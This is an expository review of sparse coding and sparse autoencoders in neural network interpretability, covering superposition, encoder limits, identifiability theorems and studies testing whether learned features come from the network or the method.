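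Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of another cause of polysemanticity, one that doesn't require directions to overlap. Suppose four equally common features each predict a different next word, and a network has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts perfectly when A is present and assigns the correct word a probability of one third otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the correct word always gets a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

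Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Some direct evidence supports the related idea that features add linearly. Klindt and colleagues found that a vision transformer's representation of an elephant with a pink ball was close to the sum of its representations of each object alone. The pattern held across a small set of examples, and adding the images' pixels did not produce it.

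### Sparse autoencoders on language models

In a 2022 interim report, Sharkey and colleagues used an SAE to find an overcomplete dictionary in a one-layer transformer. Cunningham and others extended the method to somewhat larger models. This led to the paper by Huben and colleagues, who reported that SAE latents were less polysemantic than the directions PCA and ICA found, especially in early layers.

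Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer in much more detail. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 elements, which included latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing data as text.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used SAEs to extract features from a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on another, OpenAI's GPT-4. These results showed that SAEs could work at that scale, but finding interpretable latents does not establish that the dictionary is complete or that the network computes with those units.

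### What one pass misses

Because an SAE replaces the search with a single pass, it can miss the sparsest code, as the two-pixel dictionary shows. Suppose the SAE's weights are tied, so that each latent's filter is the same as its dictionary element, and all three latents share one threshold. The input (1, 1) matches the elements with strengths of 1, 1 and 1.41, so coding it with the third latent alone requires a threshold of at least 1. The input (1, 0) matches them with strengths of 1, 0 and 0.71, and coding it with the first latent alone requires a threshold below 1, so no shared threshold works for both inputs.

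The filters have to differ from the dictionary elements. Separate thresholds alone would not help, because the first latent's match is 1 in both cases. With a filter of (1, −1), the first latent responds to (1, 0) but not to (1, 1), and a filter of (−1, 1) likewise makes the second respond only to (0, 1). The third can use a filter of (1.41, 1.41) with a bias of −1.41, which keeps it silent when one pixel is 1 and the other is 0. Because each latent has its own bias, this threshold does not make the other two miss faint inputs.

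This encoder matches sparse coding whenever the brighter pixel has a value of 1, but not at other strengths:

| Input | Best sparse code | Encoder's code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1.41) | (0, 0, 1.41) |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0.71) | (0.5, 0, 0.71) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1.41) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0.71) | (0, 0, 0) |

Other weights cannot solve the problem completely. To stay at zero for a single bright pixel of any strength, the third latent can't have a positive weight on either pixel. It would then need a positive bias to respond to (1, 1), but that bias would also activate it for a single faint pixel. The correct coefficient is 1.41 times the smaller pixel value, which takes an extra layer to compute because min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

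In trained SAEs, the filters differ from the dictionary elements. Bricken and colleagues found three latents for different kinds of base64 text. The latents had similar dictionary elements, but their filters pointed further apart, which helped distinguish the three kinds of text. In a replication, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's filter and its dictionary element, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

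O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder must leave a gap under general conditions. Suppose there are N features, the activations have fewer than N dimensions, and at least two features can be active together. Feature A alone should activate latent A by the right amount and leave latent B at or below zero before the ReLU, and vice versa. When both features are present, their effects on each latent add up, so latent A has the right value only if feature B contributes exactly zero to it. For this to hold for every pair, the encoder would have to separate all N features linearly, which is impossible with fewer than N dimensions.

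The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code. An encoder could still do well on most of the inputs it receives, and O'Neill and colleagues note that earlier proofs of successful recovery rely on such assumptions. They therefore measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding's estimates had a correlation with the true coefficients more than 10 per cent higher than those of the other methods, including the SAE. Its advantage was smaller when some features were much more common than others, as they probably are in real networks.

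The results were less favourable to sparse coding on real activations. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 elements on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They compared an ordinary SAE, an encoder with an extra hidden layer, and an iterative method. They sampled 500 latents from each and had GPT-4o write an explanation of each latent. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the latent, and this provided the score.

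| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per input | Median prediction score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The extra layer improved on the SAE on every measure, but the iterative method's latents were no more interpretable than the SAE's. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they had not optimised the iterative method well enough. They could not explain why the extra layer helped interpretability so much.

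### Can an encoder be too powerful?

Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder because it was easier to run on billions of inputs and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features the network itself could not access. Exact compressed sensing is computationally intractable in general, so the network is not doing it. An SAE's encoder resembles a transformer layer, so it should recover roughly what such a layer can.

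O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because a transformer's activations are the product of many rounds of computation. Their point about the activations' complexity is fair, but Bricken and colleagues were concerned with what the rest of the network can extract from them. In a deep network, several later layers could together extract more than a single layer could. Higher interpretability scores do not settle the disagreement, because people can find a latent easy to explain even if the network does not use it.

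### Newer variants and the position in 2026

Much of the later work has changed how SAEs set latents to zero. The penalty on the sum of activations shrinks every active latent, even when its feature is clearly present. A JumpReLU SAE avoids this by giving each latent a learned threshold and leaving values above it unchanged. Rehn and Sommer's fixed penalty per active unit had a similar effect for elements at right angles. Gated SAEs use one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength.

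Gao and colleagues used the k-sparse approach of Makhzani and Frey, which also avoids shrinkage but gives simple and complicated inputs the same number of active latents. Batch Top-k SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. To study how a transformer component changes its input, researchers often use a transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder has the same kind of sparse hidden layer, but it predicts the component's output from its input.

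Barez and colleagues describe SAEs as a standard tool with systematic failures, and find no variant that is best for every purpose. Better reconstruction at the same sparseness does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half of their features. Latents can also have unexpected gaps, as when a latent for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead. Barez and colleagues advise treating a dictionary as one valid approximate description and not as the network's true features.

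Judging the description is also difficult. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared common measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality on vision models. They found that the measures did not correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score that they had checked in a user study.

### From hypothesis to instrument

Olshausen and Field applied a sparse objective to photographs to propose why V1 cells have the receptive fields they do. Their model learned without neural recordings, so its resemblance to V1 counted as evidence for that explanation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), however, is trained on recorded activations from the network it is used to interpret. A language model is trained to predict text, usually with no sparsity term in its loss. Researchers apply the sparse objective separately to describe what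 that training produced.

Early sparse coding models learned too few round receptive fields, which was a problem for them as explanations of V1. An SAE cannot fail in quite that way, because it fits its dictionary to the same activations it describes. It still assumes that those activations are sums of a few meaningful directions, which could be false. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are just a convenient description.

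Researchers could check their interpretations of SAE latents independently of the training objective, which ignores how activations affect the rest of the network. They could subtract a latent's contribution and see whether the model's predictions change as its interpretation suggests. This can show that the latent's direction matters to the network, but not that it is a basic unit, since removing a mixture of several features would also change the predictions.

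Some researchers have gone back to using the sparse objective to train the network itself. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Miller and colleagues that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE whose dictionary elements are kept nearly at right angles to each other. Because the objective shaped this model's features, it does help explain them.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

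Both uses of sparse coding apply to InceptionV1, an image classifier whose first layer contains Gabor filters and colour units. Earlier researchers had catalogued its early neurons one by one, as physiologists catalogue cells in V1, but could not interpret some of them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on activations from five early layers in response to ImageNet photographs, with two to eight times as many dictionary elements as inputs.

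One neuron in the second layer seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. The SAE split it into latents for brightness gradients at different orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A neuron in a later layer that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

The network also has a well-studied family of curve-detecting neurons, each preferring a different orientation, with gaps at orientations that no neuron prefers. Gorton tested the SAE's latents on artificial curves of various orientations and radii. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, while others filled several of the gaps. The layer therefore contained information about those curves in combinations of neurons, which cataloguing neurons one by one had missed. But orientation is continuous, so the number of separate detectors might depend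 on the size of the dictionary as well as on the network.

Gorton calls the study a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic comparison. SAEs also may not be the best way to find interpretable features in such networks. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which K-means clustering scored higher than SAEs on measures of interpretability. K-means amounts to a sparse code with exactly one active unit.

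Gorton's SAEs also show how the sparseness penalty affects the latents they learn. One neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the single-curve latents rose.

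## Is the sparsity in the data or put there by the objective?

As Gorton's curve latents show, a sparse code depends on the penalty as well as the data. The two are easy to confuse because "sparse" is used in three ways. It can mean that causes in the world are rarely present, as elephants rarely appear in photographs, or that the units of a brain or network are rarely active. It can also describe a penalty that pushes a code towards few active elements, whatever the data are like.

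Units can be active often even when the causes in the data are rare. Suppose that 400 causes each occur independently in 1 per cent of inputs, and that a linear layer of 30 units gives each cause a random direction. At least one cause is present in 98 per cent of inputs, and any cause that is present affects practically every unit. Conversely, a unit with a high threshold is rarely active even if its input is pure noise.

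Klindt and colleagues assume that the causes behind real data are sparse, because any one image contains only a few of the possible objects. That seems reasonable for objects, but it is less obvious for properties such as brightness, which every image has.

### What a penalty does to noise

A common measure of how peaked a distribution is, and of how heavy its tails are, is kurtosis. For a coefficient a with an average of zero,

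$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\langle a^4 \rangle}{\langle a^2 \rangle^2} - 3$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 0, and sparse coefficients have a high positive one. But a penalty can produce a high kurtosis by itself. With dictionary elements at right angles, a penalty of λ|a| reduces the size of each coefficient by λ and sets the small ones to zero. Applying this to Gaussian noise of variance 1 gives:

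| λ | Coefficients active | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 32% | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 27.7 |

The noise contains no rare causes, and no set of orthogonal elements suits it better than another, because rotating it leaves its distribution unchanged. Yet its code looks very sparse when λ is large. A code's sparseness is therefore evidence about the data only when compared with that of another code produced under the same penalty.

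### The two controls of 1996

Olshausen and Field made such a comparison by measuring the coefficients of natural image patches before training, when the dictionary elements were still random, and again afterwards. The kurtosis was already 7.0 with the random elements, which they attribute to the penalty. Learning raised it to 20 and reduced the entropy of the coefficients from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. Only these changes are evidence of structure in the images. A kurtosis of 20 would mean little by itself, because a strong enough penalty produces a higher kurtosis in the coefficients of Gaussian noise.

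A saving of 0.6 bits in each of 192 coefficients comes to about 115 bits per patch, far more than the 4 bits Eichhorn and colleagues found when they compared ICA with random whitening. But they used lossless codes, whereas a sparse code leaves out part of the image, and how much it leaves out can depend on the dictionary. The 115 bits are therefore a real saving only if both dictionaries reconstruct the patches equally well.

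The other control used artificial images. Olshausen and Field built one set from sparse pixels, one from sparse gratings and one from sparse, overlapping Gabor functions. The algorithm started from random elements each time and recovered the components they had used. Every form of the penalty they tried gave the same results. This is good evidence that the penalty alone doesn't produce Gabor-like elements.

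PCA could not have passed the same test, because sparse pixels and sparse gratings of equal variance have the same covariance matrix. The test with sparse pixels also shows that the algorithm needs little sparseness. The pixel values followed a two-sided exponential distribution, which has an excess kurtosis of only 3 and almost never produces a value of exactly zero.

All three test datasets contained sparse components that added together, as the model assumes. The tests show that the algorithm finds such components when they exist, but not what it returns when they don't.

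### Contrast can look like sparseness

Photographs also give many filters a peaked output distribution for a reason unrelated to edges. Contrast varies from place to place, so a filter whose weights sum to zero has weak outputs over sky or a plain wall and strong ones over foliage. If a filter's output is Gaussian everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1 in 90 per cent of places and 5 in the rest, the output's kurtosis over the whole image is 13.5, whatever the filter's shape. On real photographs, this variation in contrast predicts the output distribution of such filters well.

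Variation in contrast could also explain part of the rise in kurtosis from 7.0 to 20. Random dictionary elements cover the whole patch, while the learned ones are mostly small. If the two halves of a patch vary in contrast independently, a filter confined to one half has a kurtosis of 13.5, but a filter spread evenly over both has only 6.7, because it averages high and low contrast. Learning could therefore have raised the kurtosis just by making the elements local. If only contrast mattered, making them oriented would not have raised it further, so contrast is at most part of the explanation. Images with natural variations in contrast but no edges could be used to measure how much of the rise it explains.

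Kurtosis is a poor objective for the same reason. Among the filters tested on natural images, the difference between two neighbouring pixels had the highest kurtosis but also the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, and no simple cell has a receptive field like that. Sparse coding avoids this solution because it also has to reconstruct the image, including its coarse structure.

### When the data determine the dictionary

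Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, study whether a sparse code for data with sparse causes must find those causes or could find others that fit equally well. They assume noiseless data, with each input x = Φa, where the columns of Φ are m dictionary elements and at most k of the coefficients in a are non-zero. They prove that the dictionary and the coefficients are identifiable under two conditions.

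One is that no input has two different codes with k or fewer active elements. This requires every set of 2k elements to be linearly independent (or the whole dictionary, if it has fewer than 2k elements). The inputs must therefore have at least 2k dimensions if the dictionary has at least that many elements. The other is that the data contain enough examples of each combination of elements. With randomly drawn coefficients, it is enough to have k + 1 examples of every possible combination of k elements, for a total of

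$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

The two-pixel dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) meets the first condition if k = 1, since no two of its elements are parallel. If every image contains only one element, the images lie along three lines, and any three-element dictionary that explains each image with one coefficient must have one element along each line. If images can contain two elements, the condition fails. Any two elements that aren't parallel can then rebuild every image, so the data don't favour the original dictionary over any other.

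The formula gives a very large number of samples for larger dictionaries, about 40 billion for 64 elements with eight active at a time. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that experiments with moderate compression seem to need much less data.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend the result to noisy data. If the noise is small enough, the error in each recovered element is at most proportional to the noise. They also show that the data need not include every combination of elements. For example, if 64 elements are arranged in an 8 × 8 grid and only elements from the same row or column are used together, there are 16 combinations of eight instead of about 4.4 billion. This works because each element is the only one that its row and column share, which distinguishes it from the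 rest.

Garfinkle and Hillar suggest that these theorems might explain why so many algorithms find Gabor-like elements in photographs. However, the theorems assume that the data have sparse causes, and photographs may satisfy this only roughly. The theorems also concern the best solution, which a learning algorithm may not reach. One can check afterwards whether a particular dictionary and its coefficients meet the theorems' conditions, but no efficient general method is known.

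### What comes back when the conditions fail

A code can fail to recover the original features without reconstructing the inputs poorly. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example in which each input is a single element of length 1, and all the elements are at right angles. If the allowed error is 0.71, the code can replace two of the elements with their average and still reconstruct every input within that error. This merges two features into one and leaves one place in the dictionary empty.

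A dictionary that is too large can still recover most of the original elements. In the grid example, a dictionary with ten elements too many is guaranteed to include at least 54 of the original 64, to within the noise. The theorem doesn't cover what the other elements will be.

Features that always occur together are harder to separate. If two elements are either both active or both inactive, any other two elements in the same plane can replace them without increasing the number of active coefficients. Something similar happens with an element φ₀ that is active in every input. One can add any multiple c of it to another element φ₁ and compensate by changing its own coefficient:

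$$a_0\varphi_0 + a_1\varphi_1 = (a_0 - c\,a_1)\,\varphi_0 + a_1(\varphi_1 + c\,\varphi_0)$$

Both sides use two elements, so counting active coefficients cannot determine how much of a constant feature belongs in the others. A penalty on coefficient size might determine c, but its value would then come from the penalty rather than the data.

A sparse code can also capture structure in the data that is hard to recognize in its dictionary. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment that randomly mixed the pixels of each 16 × 16 natural image patch into half as many numbers, then trained a sparse code on the result. The learned elements looked like noise. But when the experimenters correlated the coefficients with the original patches, the familiar Gabor functions appeared, which showed that the sparse structure had survived the mixing.

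### Rare features without a sparseness penalty

A network can respond to sparseness in its data even if its objective never mentions it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with artificial data, in which they knew the true features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses n features into a smaller number of hidden dimensions and tries to recover them:

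$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which weights that feature's error in the loss. The loss contains no sparseness term, and S is purely a property of the data.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the result depended on S. When every feature was always present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When features were absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon. A linear version without the ReLU stored only the most important features at every level of sparsity, much as PCA would.

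A smaller case shows why. Suppose two equally important features have to share one dimension, and each is present with probability p = 1 − S. The network could store the first and always output the average for the second, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is present, the sign of h shows which one it is, and the ReLU sets the other feature's output to zero. The reconstruction is therefore perfect unless both features are present, and the loss is p²/3.

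| p | Store one feature | Store both, with ReLU | Store both, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.0066 |

Storing both becomes better than storing one when p falls below 4/7. In the linear network, each feature disturbs the other's output whenever it is present, so storing both at full strength always gives twice the loss of storing one. Storing them more weakly can at best equal the loss from storing one.

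The two losses cross, so the best solution can switch abruptly as features become rarer. Elhage and colleagues also found such sharp transitions in trained networks. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case without biases exactly and found another solution, in which the network stores roughly the sum of two unrelated features when both are common and important. He also found that some transitions are gradual.

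Rare features and a penalty on activations are both called "sparsity", but they have nearly opposite effects. A network tends to store more features in each dimension when the features are rarer, and fewer when its activity is penalised. When Elhage and colleagues penalised the absolute values of the hidden activations, superposition disappeared and the loss rose, because the penalty removed less important features.

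Superposition in these models depends on a nonlinearity and the way the network learns, as well as on rare features in the data. Researchers at Redwood Research repeated the experiments and found that the transitions depend considerably on the activation function. Adam Jermyn and colleagues changed the training and starting weights of similar networks and obtained units that each represented a single feature, in some cases apparently without the networks performing worse.

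Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks. Their best argument that real features are rare enough for this is that language models can produce facts about people with only a modest public presence, who probably each appear less than once in a million tokens (the words and word fragments the models read). This argument is convincing for names but applies less to grammar or tone, which affect nearly every sentence.

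### Common and correlated features

Elhage and colleagues also changed the frequency of one feature at a time. They started with five equally rare features arranged in a pentagon. When they made one more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. Common features therefore take up more of a network's capacity, even when all features are equally important.

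Correlated features behave differently. Elhage and colleagues trained a network on six features in three pairs. Both members of a pair were always present together, but their values were unrelated. When the pairs were very rare, all six features had their own directions, arranged in a hexagon with partners side by side. As the pairs became more common, the members of each pair merged, so the network kept their sum, (a + b)/√2, and lost their difference. When the pairs were common enough, the network learned the same solution as PCA.

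This limits what sparse coding can recover from a trained network. Once a network has merged two features, its activations no longer contain the difference between them, so no dictionary can separate them, no matter how many samples it is trained on. The merged direction is still a good description of what the network represents, although it isn't one of the causes that generated the data.

Features that never occur together are easier to store. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put such features in opposite directions, which makes sense because two features stored this way interfere only when both are present.

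### Quiet units that nobody asked for

Some trained transformers have sparse activity even though their training includes no penalty on activity. In a hidden layer with ReLU units, most units can be exactly zero for any given token. Part of this sparsity doesn't depend on training, so sparse activity alone doesn't show that the features in text are rare. If the weights are random and symmetric around zero, with no biases, each unit is zero for about half of all inputs. Only activity well below that level needs further explanation.

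Sparse activations could come from rare features in the data, but they could also come from the biases. In the toy models, a negative bias helps remove small amounts of interference between features, and a similar bias on a hidden unit would keep it inactive more often. The training procedure might also reduce activity for reasons unrelated to the data. Training the same network on random inputs or random labels helps distinguish these possibilities, because any sparsity that remains can't come from rare features in natural text or images. With activation functions that don't produce exact zeros, the answer also depends on how small an activation has to be to count as inactive.

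Even where rare features are the cause, we can't tell how rare the features are from the activity of the units. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 hidden units, the units represented single features if these were common and mixtures if they were rare. A unit that responds to one feature present in 1 per cent of inputs is active 1 per cent of the time. If superposition makes it respond to 20 such features, all independent, it is active about 18 per cent of the time.

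Elhage and colleagues point out that a network can also be designed to take advantage of rare features. A mixture-of-experts model divides its units into blocks and runs only a few for each token, so it can have many more units for the same computation. They expect such models to have less superposition, because a rare feature can have its own unit with little extra computation. Most units in these models are inactive by design, so we can't learn anything about the text by counting them.

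## Do sparse autoencoder features come from the network or from the autoencoder?

A latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can look meaningful for three reasons. The network may have learned to compute the property that the latent detects. The property may come straight from the text, since even an untrained network gives each word its own pattern of activity. Or the SAE's objective may have created the latent by dividing the activations in a way that keeps few latents active but plays no part in the network's computation.

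Researchers try to separate these sources by changing one part of the set-up at a time. In the table, an embedding is the vector that represents a token when it enters the network.

| Change | What stays the same | Latents that survive don't depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Give the network random weights | Text, SAE training | What the network learned |
| Replace the token embeddings with noise | Network, SAE training | The text |
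| Freeze part of the SAE at random values | Network, text | What that part would have learned |
| Retrain the SAE with a different start, size or sparsity rule | Network, text | That choice |

### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of each model with random weights. One version was the model before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each embedding, so that a word had a different input every time it appeared.

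They then scored the interpretability of 100 latents from each SAE, much as O'Neill and colleagues had. A language model explained each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens activate it. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On standard measures of reconstruction, trained and random networks were also mostly closer to each other than to the control. The interpretability score therefore depends heavily on the text but, in large models, hardly at all on whether the network was trained.

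The latents of trained and random networks did differ in how widely their activity spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy, which is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way, so their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference because a latent for a single token is very easy to explain. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, though, since the latents in the noise control also had high entropy.

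Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the results for small Pythia models, where random networks scored relatively poorly. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are rare and their rarity is related to their meaning, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. Another likely reason is that a random network can't easily compute where the pieces are. Whether there is a knight on f3 depends on the whole sequence of moves, while the presence of a particular word depends on one token.

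Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the high scores of random networks. One is that the text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. If the inputs are x = Dz, where D is a dictionary and z is sparse, multiplying by a random matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which has the same sparse causes and a different dictionary. The other explanation is that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, SAEs could code the outputs about equally sparsely whether the inputs were sparse mixtures or Gaussian noise.

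They found some support for both explanations and did not determine which matters more in transformers. Amplification alone seems unlikely to account for the interpretability scores, because sparse structure that a network makes out of noise would have no consistent relation to words, and an explanation would have nothing to describe.

According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the procedure for generating and scoring explanations. Their objection concerns the metric, which Heap and colleagues also criticise. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained transformers have learned.

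### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial data in which they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each input by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right number of latents, and the right number were active on average.

When all the features were equally common, a TopK (k-sparse) SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as they seem to be in language models. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features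 and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can reconstruct well while missing many features because some features are active much more often than others. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarest half account for less than 1 per cent, so finding a rare feature barely reduces the reconstruction error.

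Korznikov and colleagues regard their test as easier than the real problem because its features occur independently, but it may be harder in another respect because its features are more crowded. In compressed sensing, the number of dimensions needed to recover K active features out of N grows with K log(N/K). This expression is about 102 for the test, which has 20 active features out of 3,200 and only 100 dimensions. For the SAEs they trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active, it is about 980, and Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If Gemma's features were as numerous and as sparse as those latents, they would be less crowded than the artificial ones. Still, TopK succeeded when the artificial features were equally common, so the crowding did not make recovery impossible.

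### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. One version froze the decoder at random values, which fixed the dictionary elements. Another froze the encoder's filters instead. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each dictionary element move but required it to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

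They used layers of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3-8B, a larger language model. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they measured probing and editing. Probing tests how well the single most informative latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing swaps latents between prompts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having Parisians speak French. The results for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma were:

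| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best restricted version scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, so these metrics can't be used to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

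No single restricted version did well on everything, so "match" slightly overstates the result. The fully frozen decoder came close on probing but was much worse at editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

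The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 allows an element to be 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. The element can therefore have a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, almost thirty times the typical cosine of about 0.02 between two random directions in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of falling within the range any element can reach. But an element that points only partly towards a feature can still be useful for reconstructing or editing it.

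The fully frozen decoder is therefore the cleaner baseline, and it still kept about 87 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing in probing, which is a serious problem for the metric. This is probably partly because its encoder could still learn 73,728 filters. The filters determine when each latent is active, and probing and interpretability scores depend on that activity, so they can be high even if the dictionary elements are random. Korznikov and colleagues add that with so many latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

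### What the baselines say about metrics

If an SAE with frozen, random dictionary elements can pass a test, then a trained SAE passing it isn't evidence that its elements are the network's features. It also isn't evidence that they aren't, because the trained SAE could have found real features while the random one earned nearly the same score by other means. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgment of SAEs.

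Probing also fails to distinguish a trained SAE from a dictionary made without SAE training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) took a dictionary from a language model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final activations into scores for the next token. This dictionary kept 92 to 100 per cent of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. Both this dictionary, whose directions the network had learned, and the frozen decoder, whose directions were random, did nearly as well as a trained SAE.

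Other tests do separate trained SAEs from their controls. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from an image model to concepts that people had labelled in photographs. The scores fell clearly when the SAE was untrained or its activations were random, while some existing metrics barely changed. There is also evidence that training improves the dictionary elements. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) took a trained TopK SAE's dictionary, which was poor on its own, and used it as the starting point for sparse coding. Its agreement with the true features began at 0.87, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary. The random dictionary needed about 50 rounds of learning to reach the level that the SAE's dictionary reached within five.

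### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that some SAE features change with the random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined which ones do. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a dictionary element whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

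About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs. About 10 per cent were unstable and reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to details of spelling or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity, still did much less damage to GPT-2's predictions.

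The individual unstable latents rarely reappeared from one SAE to the next, but the subspace they spanned was similar. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the data determine this subspace but not the directions within it, as in PCA when the variances are equal. To check that this could happen, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

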